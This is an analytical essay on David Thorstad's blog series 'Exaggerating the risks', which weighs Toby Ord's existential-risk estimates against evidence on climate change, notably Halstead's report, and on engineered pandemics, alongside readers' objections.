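# David Thorstad's "Exaggerating the risks": a critique of existential-risk estimates

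## The series, the estimates it disputes and the evidence it asks for

In "Exaggerating the risks", a series of posts on his blog *Reflective Altruism*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that leading effective altruists put the risk of an existential catastrophe far higher than their evidence supports. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and it first became known for supporting charities that fight malaria and poverty. In *#18 David Thorstad*, a 2025 episode of their bioethics podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, Pierson and Gibert describe how a growing share of the movement's money and attention has since moved to threats such as pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). The move is based on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, or the leading one. Longtermists argue that the future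 could hold so many people that cutting the chance of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save more lives, in expectation, than the best work on malaria. Thorstad disputes the high estimates of risk that give this argument much of its urgency.

### Ord's figures

Thorstad returns most often to *The Precipice* (2020), a book by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the movement. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, and puts the chance of one in the next 100 years at 1 in 6. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, lists the forms it can take on Ord's account: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia.

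Extinction, the death of all humans, is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. A regime that took over the world, kept its subjects in misery and could never be overthrown would be another, even if nobody died early, because it would rule out every better future. A nuclear war that killed 99 percent of people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The distinction is easy to miss, and even Pierson and Gibert give Ord's 1 in 6 estimate for existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

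| Threat | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| All threats together | 1 in 6 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen threats of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other threats of human origin (dystopias and nanotechnology among them) | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
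| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |

These estimates are considered judgements more than outputs of a model. Ord explains the figure for AI in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He sees about a 50 percent chance that we build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that, if we do, we lose control of our future. Multiplying the two gives 10 percent.

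Ord hedges the table in several ways. He offers the numbers as orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and writes that each could easily be three times higher or lower. Three is roughly the square root of ten, so he is in effect claiming that he has probably picked the right power of ten. MichaelA found even that surprisingly confident for such a subject. Ord also assumes that humanity will recognize the dangers and respond, and he writes that his figures would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He advises readers not to exaggerate the risks, because people are already inclined to dismiss such claims as hyperbole.

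Ord and Thorstad agree that exaggeration does harm, but they disagree about whether Ord has exaggerated, and the gap between them is much wider than a factor of three. Thorstad is reluctant to state a probability, but has said that if pressed he would go a couple of orders of magnitude lower than Ord.

### Thorstad and the series

Thorstad came to the subject in 2020, when he took a post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre with close ties to effective altruism. His contract reserved half of his time for longtermism. He moved to Vanderbilt University in 2023. He has never considered himself a member of the movement, but he told Pierson and Gibert that he admires its generosity and, above all, its early insistence on rigorous evidence, such as randomised trials, before giving money to a charity. He objects that the movement dropped this demand when it turned to the far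 future.

Thorstad is an unusual critic because he shares much of the philosophy of the people he criticises. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) says that he accepts or is sympathetic to consequentialism (only outcomes make acts right or wrong), totalism (an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so additional happy people improve it) and maximising expected value (weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest sum). He also lists fanaticism, the view that a minute chance of a vast enough good can outweigh a modest good that is certain. When he arrived in Oxford, many people there thought that these views led almost inevitably to longtermism. Thorstad keeps most of them but rejects both longtermism and the high estimates of risk.

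Given this combination of views, Thorstad has to argue about the numbers in Ord's table, which a critic could ignore if they thought that we owe nothing to people who may never exist. By 2025 he had become a little less comfortable with fanaticism, but he told Pierson and Gibert that he still knew of no decision theory he liked that avoided it.

The blog began around December 2022 under the name *Ineffective Altruism*, which Thorstad changed after readers took it for mockery.

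| Parts | Subject | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | by May 2023 |
| 2–5 | Climate change: Ord's estimate, then John Halstead's study of the subject | by May 2023 |
| 6–8 | AI: Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking systems | 6 and 7 by May 2023, 8 later that year |
| 9–12 | Biology: reasons for doubt (9–11), estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (12) | by December 2023 |
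| 13 | Biology: Ord's arguments | 29 December 2023 |
| 14–17 | Biology: the philosopher Will MacAskill (14), language models (15 and 16), lessons (17) | 2024 |

In *Blog update* (2024), Thorstad wrote that he hoped to add many more posts in 2025. He was considering a group of posts on past alarms, including overestimates of the danger from self-replicating nanobots, and on Petra Kosonen's argument that present predictions of doom are likely to fail because past ones did. It is unclear whether any of this became a Part 18. He returned to the theme in December 2025, in a different series on the same blog.

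### The burden of proof

Part 13 of *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad, 2023) comes closest to stating the standard Thorstad applies. He says effective altruists like to point out that the future population could be 10^20 or 10^50, but forget that probabilities can be just as extreme in the other direction. For most events, he puts the chance of ending humanity's prospects at around 10^-10, 10^-50 or lower. Even 1 in 10,000 is therefore a strong claim that needs a solid argument. If specialists in the field doubt the claim, the argument has to be stronger and more detailed. It also cannot consist only of facts that the doubters already accept.

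This last requirement follows from how evidence works. The odds of a claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Laboratories sometimes let pathogens escape, and people would expect such accidents whether they put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 or 1 in 30,000. The multiplier is therefore close to 1, and even a long and alarming list of escapes does little to decide between the two estimates.

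The same calculation explains the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which Thorstad takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Raising a claim's probability from a prior (the probability before the evidence) of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 30 requires evidence about 34 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. From a prior of one in a million, the evidence must be about 34,000 times more likely. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, Part 6, concludes that it is not enough to show that an extraordinary claim is physically possible, that nothing rules it out, or that a few considerations support it.

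The argument then depends on which claims are extraordinary. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that by "extraordinary" he means implausible, and that "all of the disagreement is about priors". He said that after an hour's conversation he and his opponents usually agree that there is little evidence either way, but he still calls the claims crazy, they still call them plausible, and neither side has further reasons to give. A commenter on Part 13 who goes by calebp, and who broadly shares Thorstad's doubts, objected that the post treats Ord's estimates as extremely high without justifying that or proposing another figure. Another commenter, Joshua Blake, answered that the justification is the expert scepticism that Thorstad cites. If so, the standard depends heavily on what the experts really think, which readers have also disputed in the biological case.

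In *Epistemics*, Part 10, Thorstad (2025) argues for starting with low probabilities. At most one of several competing claims about the long-term future can be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. No more than a hundred such claims can have a 1 percent chance each, but there is no limit to the number of futures one can describe. His example is a "time of carols", in which everybody must listen to Christmas carols without end, and he would readily give it a probability below 1 in 10^100.

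The arithmetic is sound for detailed stories like that one. It proves much less about the claim that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe this century, because that claim covers a huge number of detailed stories and the only alternative is that it is false. Giving such a broad claim a low prior requires facts about how often such things happen.

In the interview Thorstad gave some reasons to think human extinction unlikely. Many species last for millions of years. He could name only one mammal that disease has wiped out, a rat confined to a single island, whereas humans are numerous, widely scattered and able to make vaccines. Ord reasons in much the same way about natural threats. He told Wiblin and colleagues that our species has survived for some 2,000 centuries, which would have been almost impossible at a risk of 1 percent per century (a chance of about one in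 500 million). He concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. But the inference holds only for dangers that were there all along, and most of Ord's 1 in 6 estimate comes from technologies that our ancestors did not have. The inference also concerns only extinction, and Thorstad admits that including collapse and dystopia makes matters more complicated.

### Regression to the inscrutable

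Thorstad's other general charge is that effective altruists place "increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks", which he calls a regression to the inscrutable. Ord's figures fit this description. The rows for AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories add up to about 98 percent of the total, while asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, which scientists have studied for decades, contribute very little. MichaelA, an admirer of the book, was surprised that Ord rated "unforeseen" threats some 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

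Thorstad's explanation to Pierson and Gibert of how this came about resembles the story of the boy who cried wolf. In his account, people proposed one threat after another, researchers investigated and found extinction very unlikely, and people then became alarmed about the threats that nobody could investigate.

Pierson offered an innocent explanation. If careful study has ruled out the familiar threats, the remaining worry should be about the threats that study can't rule out. Thorstad agreed, but only if we already know that the total risk is high. In that case, ruling out some threats would give us more reason to suspect the others, but otherwise it should lower our estimate of the total.

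Suppose there are ten threats, each with a 2 percent chance of happening, and no two can happen together, so the total is 20 percent. Research then shows that eight pose no risk. Someone with independent grounds for the 20 percent total should now give the remaining two 10 percent each, while someone without such grounds should leave them at 2 percent each and accept a total of 4 percent. Thorstad goes further and says that the estimates for the remaining two should also fall, "pretty heavily". That conclusion requires a premise beyond the arithmetic, namely that the same people, using the same methods, overrated all ten, so that their mistakes about eight count against their judgement of the other two.

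*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) gives a statistical reason to take that premise seriously, known as the optimizer's curse. When someone ranks causes by error-prone estimates, the causes at the top tend to be those whose estimates erred upwards, and the errors are largest where the least is known. The top estimates therefore tend to be too high, and uncertain causes are overrepresented among them, even if everyone reasoned in good faith. titotal disclaims expertise in the subject, and the optimizer's curse alone cannot show that a given threat is small, because a technology that does not yet exist may be both hard to study and dangerous.

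Pierson also pressed Thorstad on how many people would have to be wrong if he is right. She cited surveys in which experienced forecasters put the risk this century at about 1 in 100 and specialists at about 1 in 20. Thorstad replied that the individual answers vary so widely that they look like noise, and that averaging them inflates the result when the true value is tiny. His point about averaging is a fair objection to a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, but a much weaker one to a median, which those answers barely change.

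### Evidence about a future that has not happened

The obvious problem with Thorstad's standard is that he asks for evidence about technologies nobody has built yet. Steven Byrnes made this point in a comment on Part 13, where Thorstad had cited researchers who found little empirical support for fears about do-it-yourself biology. Byrnes pointed out that Ord's estimate covers the rest of the century, and that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023. Even if we could be certain that it will be, there would be no empirical support for it today.

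Pierson and Gibert raised the same problem with a historical example. Someone in 1750 who predicted moon landings and the end of smallpox would have sounded absurd and could have offered little proof. Thorstad did not deny that absurd-sounding predictions can come true, but he said what matters is how likely we are to recognise the true ones and how likely we are to mistake false ones for true. Asked about a philanthropist in 1930 who set out to protect the future, he doubted that the philanthropist would have foreseen the Second World War. He added that wealthy Americans of the time were fond of eugenics and might well have funded it.

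His interviewers thought that effective altruists had done better, having warned of pandemics before COVID-19 and of AI before most people cared. Thorstad answered that they had warned of *existential* catastrophes, which have not happened, and that failed predictions should be counted too. His main example is nanotechnology. By his account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI risk, once feared that self-replicating nanobots would kill everyone, and founded an institute to build a superhuman AI, which he saw as the only defence. Yudkowsky later decided that the AI would kill everyone. Kosonen's argument draws a general rule from such cases. One weakness of the rule is that the record it relies on could never include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

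Vasco Grilo, who had cross-posted Part 13 to the EA Forum, gave the best reply to Byrnes. Grilo accepted the point about 2085 but argued that we still have some evidence to use. For instance, one could check whether laboratory accidents have become more common as reading DNA has become cheaper, and project the trend forward. Vaccines and protective equipment will improve over the same decades, so it is not obvious whether the overall risk will rise or fall. On this reading, Thorstad is asking for a detailed argument about which capabilities would have to be developed, who would use them, and why defences would fail. People can make such arguments about the future, as engineers and insurers routinely do.

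Byrnes's objection still weakens Thorstad's argument somewhat. If we cannot tell from today's laboratories that the biology of 2085 will be deadly, we cannot tell that it will be harmless either, and Thorstad does rely on present-day findings, such as how far the Soviet bioweapons programme fell short of a useful weapon. Without any evidence, nobody has a reason to change their prior estimate, whether by raising it to 1 in 30 or lowering it from there.

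## Climate change: Ord's 1 in 1,000 against the Halstead report

Thorstad starts with climate change because scientists have studied it thoroughly. In a reply to a reader, he called climate risks "among the most empirically tractable" and said that an often-cited estimate of them looked much too high. If Ord overestimated a risk with an enormous scientific literature, his estimates for less familiar risks deserve closer scrutiny.

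### How Ord reaches 1 in 1,000

Ord explains the number in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He had hoped to tell readers they could dismiss a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate, the vapour traps more heat, and the planet ends up hundreds of degrees hotter. He was reassured by a paper in *Nature* that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause this. But some models still allowed for a "moist greenhouse", with perhaps 40°C of warming, and he couldn't rule that out with much confidence. He also found no firm limit on how much carbon might escape from permafrost (frozen ground) or from methane clathrates (icy deposits of methane, many under the sea floor).

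Ord found even the ordinary forecasts alarming. Scientists at the time gave about a two-thirds chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. If humanity doubles it once or twice, the range is 1.5 to 9°C.

Ord looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming and concluded that substantial areas, such as coasts and high plateaus, would stay habitable. He said he knew of no effect of climate change that could plausibly cause extinction or an irrevocable collapse. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 comes mainly from his concern that the models aren't good enough and may be missing something. He gives nuclear winter as a precedent. The atomic bomb was built in 1945, but scientists didn't realise until the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities could cool the whole planet and ruin harvests.

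In Part 2 of the series, Thorstad argues that this estimate is undersupported, and Ord comes close to conceding this in his own account. A reader called Ramiro objected that Ord was adjusting a prior for human extinction, not modelling scenarios. That is a fair description of what Ord did, but the size of a prior also needs justification. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that scientists have overlooked a serious mechanism, and a 1 in 20 chance that it would be fatal. Together these give 1 in 1,000. Making each guess ten times smaller gives 1 in 100,000. The history of nuclear winter is consistent with both estimates, because it shows that experts can overlook a mechanism for decades, but not how often such a mechanism would end civilisation.

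### Emissions and warming

In Parts 3 to 5, Thorstad draws his evidence from *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead 2023), a book-length study that John Halstead first released in 2022 as part of the research for Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Halstead breaks the problem into how much carbon we emit, how much warming follows, and how much damage the warming does. Thorstad concludes from the study that high estimates of the near-term climate risk have no credible scientific support.

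The first two parts account for much of Halstead's optimism. Some earlier work assumed that 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon remained in fossil fuels, but estimates of how much people could extract range from 1 to 3 trillion. Cheaper clean energy and stronger policy had also made the worst emissions scenarios unlikely. In 2022 he put the most likely warming on current policy at about 2.7°C above pre-industrial levels, with about a 5 percent chance of 4°C. He put the chance of 6°C at well below 1 percent, though it had once seemed higher than 10 percent.

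The central forecast has barely changed since Halstead's report. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects about 2.8°C of warming this century on current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carry out their pledges in full. Warming has a two-thirds chance of staying below each UN figure, so these aren't quite the same measure as Halstead's. The argument about catastrophe depends much more on the small chances of 4°C, 6°C and beyond, which are hard to infer from a central forecast.

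### Crop failure and heat stress

Warming could end civilisation by starvation only if it cut food production almost everywhere at once and kept it down. Halstead finds nothing like this at the levels of warming now expected. Climate change will damage harvests, but he expects better farming to more than make up for it, so that even at 4°C the average person would have more food than today. He also judges the risk of ecosystem collapse destroying agriculture to be minimal. Many people would still suffer, because the worst losses would fall on poor countries near the equator, some of which have had hardly any sustained economic growth.

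Heat could cause an existential catastrophe more directly if it made most inhabited land unsurvivable. The usual measure of heat stress is wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity to show how well a body can cool itself by sweating. Outdoor work becomes difficult or impossible above about 31°C on this scale. At 2.7°C of global warming, parts of the tropics and subtropics would pass 32°C on one to ten days a year, much like the hottest places around the Persian Gulf today. At 5°C of warming, if nobody adapted or moved, people in the tropics could do only about 40 percent of the outdoor labour they otherwise could.

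One study that Halstead uses estimates that heat will cause about 1 million additional deaths a year by 2100 with 2.7°C of warming, and 5 million with 4.4°C. He thinks these figures are too pessimistic, partly because air conditioning explains only 15 to 20 percent of the fall in heat deaths in rich countries. He reasons that if the study has missed the other causes of that fall, adaptation might be up to five times as effective as the study assumes, which would prevent all the additional deaths at 4.4°C. This seems too hopeful, as it requires poor countries to repeat everything that rich ones did. But even if he were wrong by a factor of ten, the deaths would fall far short of extinction. At 11°C, most people would face lethal heat at some point in the year where they now live, but Halstead still expects people to survive at high latitudes, at high altitudes and in air-conditioned buildings.

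### Sea-level rise, tipping points and the distant past

To cause an existential catastrophe, seas would have to rise faster than we could build defences or move. Halstead gives 75 cm as the most likely rise this century on current policy, and more than 10 metres over the next 10,000 years. More worryingly, a collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet could add 5 metres in a century. In a roughly comparable case, parts of Tokyo sank by about 4 metres during the twentieth century, and the city adapted. In one model, defending half of the world's exposed and populated coastline against a 5-metre rise would protect over 95 percent of the coastline's residents. But New Orleans shows the danger of relying on such models. It had the money and the engineers to protect itself, yet its defences failed during Hurricane Katrina, and its population has not recovered. Still, even if every ice cap melted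 and the sea rose by 80 metres, most of the world's land would remain above water.

Tipping points are more worrying because warming might feed on itself after people stopped burning fossil fuels. Halstead works through the candidates:

- **Permafrost.** On current policy, thawing this century would release at most about 60 billion tonnes of carbon, enough for another 0.1°C.
- **Methane clathrates.** He puts the total store at 1.5 to 2 trillion tonnes of carbon, well below the 5 trillion that Ord mentioned in the interview, and argues that most of the methane would never reach the atmosphere.
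- **Atlantic circulation.** Models give a 1 to 5 percent chance that the currents collapse at 4°C, and probably understate it. A collapse could weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa, with dire results for the people who depend on them.
- **Clouds.** One model suggests that at about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, low clouds over the oceans would break up and add 8°C to the 5°C that had already occurred.

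The cloud scenario is the most dangerous of these. Halstead thinks that 13°C of warming would probably starve billions of people, though his best guess is that farming would continue in places such as Canada and Russia and that civilisation would survive, "albeit greatly diminished". He admits that nobody has studied the question in depth. He is reassured mostly because that much warming is unlikely. Current policy leads to about 550 parts per million by 2100, and he puts the chance of reaching 1,200 by then below 0.1 percent. Burning all the recoverable fuel could take us past the threshold over several centuries, but he gives that a probability of 1 in 500,000.

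That last number is a forecast about politics and technology over centuries, which can't be derived from physics. Ord was much less willing to make such forecasts. He called future emissions a question for social science, on which nobody could be 99 percent confident, and imagined a new Cold War in which a superpower found it useful to emit as much as possible. Anyone who shares Ord's doubts will find it hard to reach an estimate as low as Halstead's, even if they accept everything Halstead writes about clouds.

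Past climates give some independent evidence. The planet has several times been more than 17°C warmer than in pre-industrial times without a runaway process killing all life. Halstead adds that hot or rapidly warming periods since the start of the Cretaceous, 145 million years ago, do not coincide with ecological disasters. He attributes the disasters that coincided with earlier such periods to the geography and ecology of the time, when the continents formed a single landmass.

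Ord had hoped the same record would settle the matter, but he found it less reassuring. Today's warming may be faster than any before it, and temperature records from so long ago have gaps of thousands of years, so a sharp spike lasting a century might not show up in them. Halstead concedes the point about gaps when he discusses clouds. Also, nothing alive in those hot periods depended on crops like wheat and rice. The record is good evidence that warming won't sterilise the planet, but much weaker evidence about what it would do to an agricultural civilisation.

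### Moist and runaway greenhouses

Part 5 deals with the two processes that could make the planet uninhabitable. In a moist greenhouse, a hot atmosphere fills with water vapour, which slowly escapes into space until the oceans are gone. A runaway greenhouse is the hotter, faster process that Ord had hoped to dismiss. Halstead reports that a runaway greenhouse needs at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in models, and that burning all 3 trillion tonnes of recoverable carbon would produce only about 1,600. He built several models of the risk that climate change directly causes extinction, and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

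A reader on the EA Forum objected to Halstead's passage on moist greenhouses. Halstead had treated an average temperature of 67°C as the threshold for a moist greenhouse, but the reader thought this was the temperature at which one would settle, and that the point of no return might come after only about 10°C of warming. Halstead replied that someone else had also raised problems with the passage and that he needed to revise it, but that he still thought Ord's estimate too high. His own figures give a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C of warming if we burn all the fossil fuels. If the reader was right, the danger would be remote only because we are unlikely to burn them all.

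Halstead also addresses only part of Ord's estimate. He describes the 1 in 1,000 as a chance of direct extinction based largely on these greenhouse effects, but in the interview Ord said he expected neither effect to happen and attributed the figure mainly to mechanisms that nobody has identified. Ruling out the known mechanisms should lower the estimate for unknown ones, since it shows that people have searched hard and found nothing, but it can't reduce that estimate to zero.

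### Collapse, war and cascades

Ord's figure covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, so evidence that some people would survive in Canada doesn't settle whether the figure is right. Robert Wiblin, one of Ord's interviewers, worried that a much smaller population might lack the researchers and factories to advance again. Ord answered that the world had developed with a billion people before, and that survivors would still know how our technologies work. This argument is reasonable, but survivors would have to rebuild in a hotter climate, and the most accessible coal might already be gone.

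Indirect effects are harder to dismiss. Ord treats climate change as a risk factor, something that makes other catastrophes more likely, and in the 80,000 Hours interview he guessed that it adds between 0.1 and 1 percent to the total risk this century. He doubted scenarios that require two rare disasters to coincide, because two independent 1 in 100 events happen together only once in 10,000. He found it more plausible that ordinary climate stress would distract governments and raise the largest risks by about a tenth. A tenth of his 1 in 10 estimate for AI is one percentage point. His estimate of the indirect risk therefore depends heavily on his estimate for AI, and anyone who thinks that estimate is too high should reduce this one too.

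Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk is about 1 in 100,000, at least a hundred times lower than Ord's. He considers how failed harvests could lead to civil war, and civil war to war between great powers. He finds it hard to see climate change as an important cause of war between the United States and China or Russia, and somewhat easier for India and Pakistan. He warns that there is "essentially no literature" on many of the quantities in his model, but says he struggles to get the result above 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's figure for the direct risk.

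The economic models can't settle this. The studies Halstead trusts most suggest that 4°C of warming would do damage equal to about 5 percent of global output, while others find about 25 percent. His preferred studies leave out tipping points and conflict. *The most important climate change uncertainty*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that a model that excludes war and mass migration can't show how likely they are to cause a collapse. The post argues that such models give no grounds for calling the risk low, but it does not claim that the risk is high.

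Other critics on the Forum accused Halstead of neglecting research on cascades, in which one failure sets off others across food, trade and politics. He replied that deaths from weather disasters have fallen massively over the past century, so if such shocks caused cascades, we should have seen them in the 1920s. He also asked which causes of war he had missed, and why engineered pathogens and AI would not set off cascades too. The record of disaster deaths comes from a period when most shocks were local and the rest of the world could send help, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen if several major farming regions failed in the same year. The point about pathogens and AI helps Halstead defend his ranking of the threats, which is the main purpose of his report, but it supports Thorstad's argument much less, because that argument needs the climate risk itself to be low.

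### The three lessons, and how much one report can support

Thorstad ends the climate posts with three lessons: estimates of existential risk can be too high by orders of magnitude, the evidence behind them can be very slim, and people defending them tend to fall back on threats that are hard to assess, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable".

The second lesson is the most secure, because Ord himself says he has no mechanism in mind. The third also fits, since the search for a mechanism moves from crops and heat, where there is plenty of data, to clouds and moist greenhouses, and ends with something nobody has thought of. Slim evidence for the risk is not enough to establish the first lesson. Vasco Grilo, who found the posts persuasive, observed that very slim evidence is compatible with a risk many orders of magnitude below 1 percent, but it is also compatible with a risk of 1 in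 1,000. To show that Ord's number is a hundred times too high, Thorstad has to rely on Halstead's estimate.

Thorstad can rely on Halstead's report for some of his argument. Climate scientists and economists reviewed it, and its case against the direct pathways draws on published research that readers can check. It is much weaker on war and collapse, where Halstead is largely guessing. Halstead is also a longtermist who did research for the climate section of *The Precipice*, and one reader complained that Thorstad was judging two effective altruists against each other when he should have compared both with climate researchers outside the movement. Ramiro also pointed Thorstad to the growing literature on worst cases. Thorstad answered that he was "quite concerned about worst cases" and thought only that outright extinction was very unlikely, even in those cases. The report gives good support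 for that narrower claim.

The Halstead report doesn't support low estimates for other risks. Halstead thinks the risks from AI, pathogens and nuclear war are much higher than most people recognise. Climate change also accounts for only about 0.6 percent of Ord's total estimate of 1 in 6, so reducing it to zero would barely change the total. To lower the total substantially, Thorstad has to find the same faults in the estimates for pathogens and AI.

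## Biological risk: Ord's 1 in 30 and the dispute over what experts think

Engineered pandemics make up about a fifth of Ord's total estimate, and Thorstad devotes more than half of the series to biological risk. He found it hard to get effective altruists to say exactly what the threat was, so he began with about a dozen reasons for doubting it. He then turned to the arguments for a high risk, starting with those of Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

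Thorstad draws on the fossil record, in which disease is known to have wiped out only one mammal, and on past plagues. Bubonic plague killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions it struck, and civilisation there faltered but recovered. Public health has also improved enormously since then. Simple measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut COVID-19 cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, and vaccines arrived during the pandemic. He also cites the Soviet bioweapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists at its height. A weapons expert he quotes concluded that in 20 years the programme never produced anything that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

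The fossil record and past plagues are strong evidence about natural diseases, but the Soviet programme and the response to COVID-19 bear more directly on engineered pathogens. The Soviet programme shows that making a useful weapon was hard with the science of the time, and the COVID-19 response shows that people can slow an outbreak once they notice it.

### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three methods

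In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) asked whether money spent on preventing human extinction would do more good than ordinary biosecurity work. To answer this, they estimated the probability of extinction in three ways.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their highest figure from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The median participant estimated a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that such answers are probably subjective and unreliable.

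Their second method starts from a US risk assessment of research on dangerous viruses, which put the annual chance of an American laboratory accident starting a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 percent. They double this to include deliberate misuse and quadruple the result to include other countries. They then assume that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". This gives a risk of between 1 in 625,000 and 1 in 12,500 per century.

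The third method extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks and wars, which roughly follow a power law: each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, that factor is about three, so a given attack has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of killing more than 5 billion people. If there is one attack a year, and an attack that deadly has a 10 percent chance of leading to extinction, the risk is about 1 in 7,000 per century. A similar calculation for war gives 1 in 20,000.

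| Method | Estimated risk | Ord's 1 in 30 is higher by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 1 in 50 by 2100 | 1.7 |
| Laboratory research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 per century | 400 to 21,000 |
| Power law, terrorism | 1 in 7,000 per century | 240 |
| Power law, war | 1 in 20,000 per century | 670 |

Thorstad concludes that many of these estimates are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, and that even the low ones have little credible support. The best-known recent attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The power-law estimate is credible only if the law holds from attacks of that size up to ones that kill 5 billion.

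But if the models are too weak to support a risk of 1 in 7,000, they also can't show that 1 in 30 is too high. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their models use historical data and so omit what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that puts advanced bioweapons within many more people's reach. They left it out because any figure for it would have been far more contentious. Ord's estimate is largely a judgement about that technology, so the table compares it with calculations that leave the technology out.

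### Ord's arguments, from natural plagues to home laboratories

Part 13 examines Ord's arguments about pandemics one by one. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. He reasons that the fossil record limits the extinction risk our ancestors faced to less than 1 in 2,000 per century. Living closer together and being more connected has made us more vulnerable since then, while medicine has made us less so. To reach even 1 percent, the risk would have to be at least 20 times what it was, which Ord thinks unlikely. He concludes that most of the remaining danger is that a pandemic causes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

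Thorstad welcomes the concession about extinction but replies that Ord only states what he needs to show, without explaining why the chance of a permanent collapse should be anywhere near 1 in 10,000. Thorstad adds that nobody thinks 10,000 reruns of COVID-19 would include even one existential catastrophe.

Steven Byrnes called that comparison misleading, since the worry is about diseases far deadlier than COVID-19. He proposed imagining 10,000 natural pandemics and asking how many would kill more than half, or more than 90 percent, of the people they infected, and what would happen then. Vasco Grilo agreed that these were the right questions, and took Thorstad's complaint to be that Ord hadn't addressed them. Byrnes has the stronger argument about COVID-19, but only answers to his questions could support Ord's number.

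Ord then lists notable laboratory escapes and concludes that even the most secure laboratories aren't safe enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu, or worse. Thorstad doesn't dispute the list, but a repeat of 1918 would not be an existential catastrophe. The thousand-page US risk assessment did not mention existential risk and modelled at most 80 million deaths, about 1 percent of humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an estimate of up to 1 billion deaths from an escaped modified pathogen, which would be the worst disaster in history but would leave about seven in eight people alive.

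Thorstad accuses Ord of selecting the frightening facts about weapons programmes. Ord reports the size of the Soviet programme, its stockpiles and its lethal accidents, but not how far it fell short of its aims. A commenter called Larks doubted that outsiders could know how far it fell short, because the Soviets would have kept their most dangerous work the most secret. The expert Thorstad quotes gives a similar caveat, saying that he is judging from what is known of the civilian side.

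Ord concedes that there is no evidence of any state trying to build a pathogen that threatened all of humanity, but suggests that deterrence could lead states to build one. Thorstad answers that states already have a more targeted deterrent in nuclear weapons, and that so serious a claim needs more than one sentence of support. His point about nuclear weapons works better for states that have them than for states that don't, which might want a cheaper substitute. But such a pathogen would also kill the population of the country using it, and Ord would need to explain why a government would build one.

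Ord's last argument is that as biotechnology spreads, more people will be able to make a dangerous pathogen, and it becomes more likely that one of them will want to use it. Thorstad cites researchers who regard this as speculation. Catherine Jefferson and her colleagues, for instance, expect any bioterrorist to use an imperfect strain and crude methods, and to cause far fewer deaths than in the popular scenarios. Byrnes's objection about the biology of 2085 applies here too. He made the same point about the Soviet programme, which had only the science of the 1980s.

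Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and spent 13 years on a biotechnology advisory board of an EU member state, sided with Thorstad in the comments. He argued that the Soviet Union stockpiled tons of material because an attack needs a large, sophisticated delivery system, and that a lone attacker would cause a regional incident at worst. Jeff Kaufman, who sets out the worry about such attackers in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, replied that Laas was overlooking contagion. A disease that spreads from person to person does not need a large delivery system, so a small release could reach most of the world. It might spread too fast to contain, or go unnoticed until a great many people had caught it.

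Kaufman's reply defeats the argument from stockpiles, at least for contagious diseases, but it doesn't show how a terrible pandemic would become an existential catastrophe. For that, Millett and Snyder-Beattie say, the disease would also have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection and treatment. But they note that some Native American peoples lost 86 to 98 percent of their population after European diseases arrived. The worst traits of diseases each exist somewhere in nature, but no known disease has them all. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think biotechnology might combine them, though neither they nor Ord offers much evidence of how likely that is.

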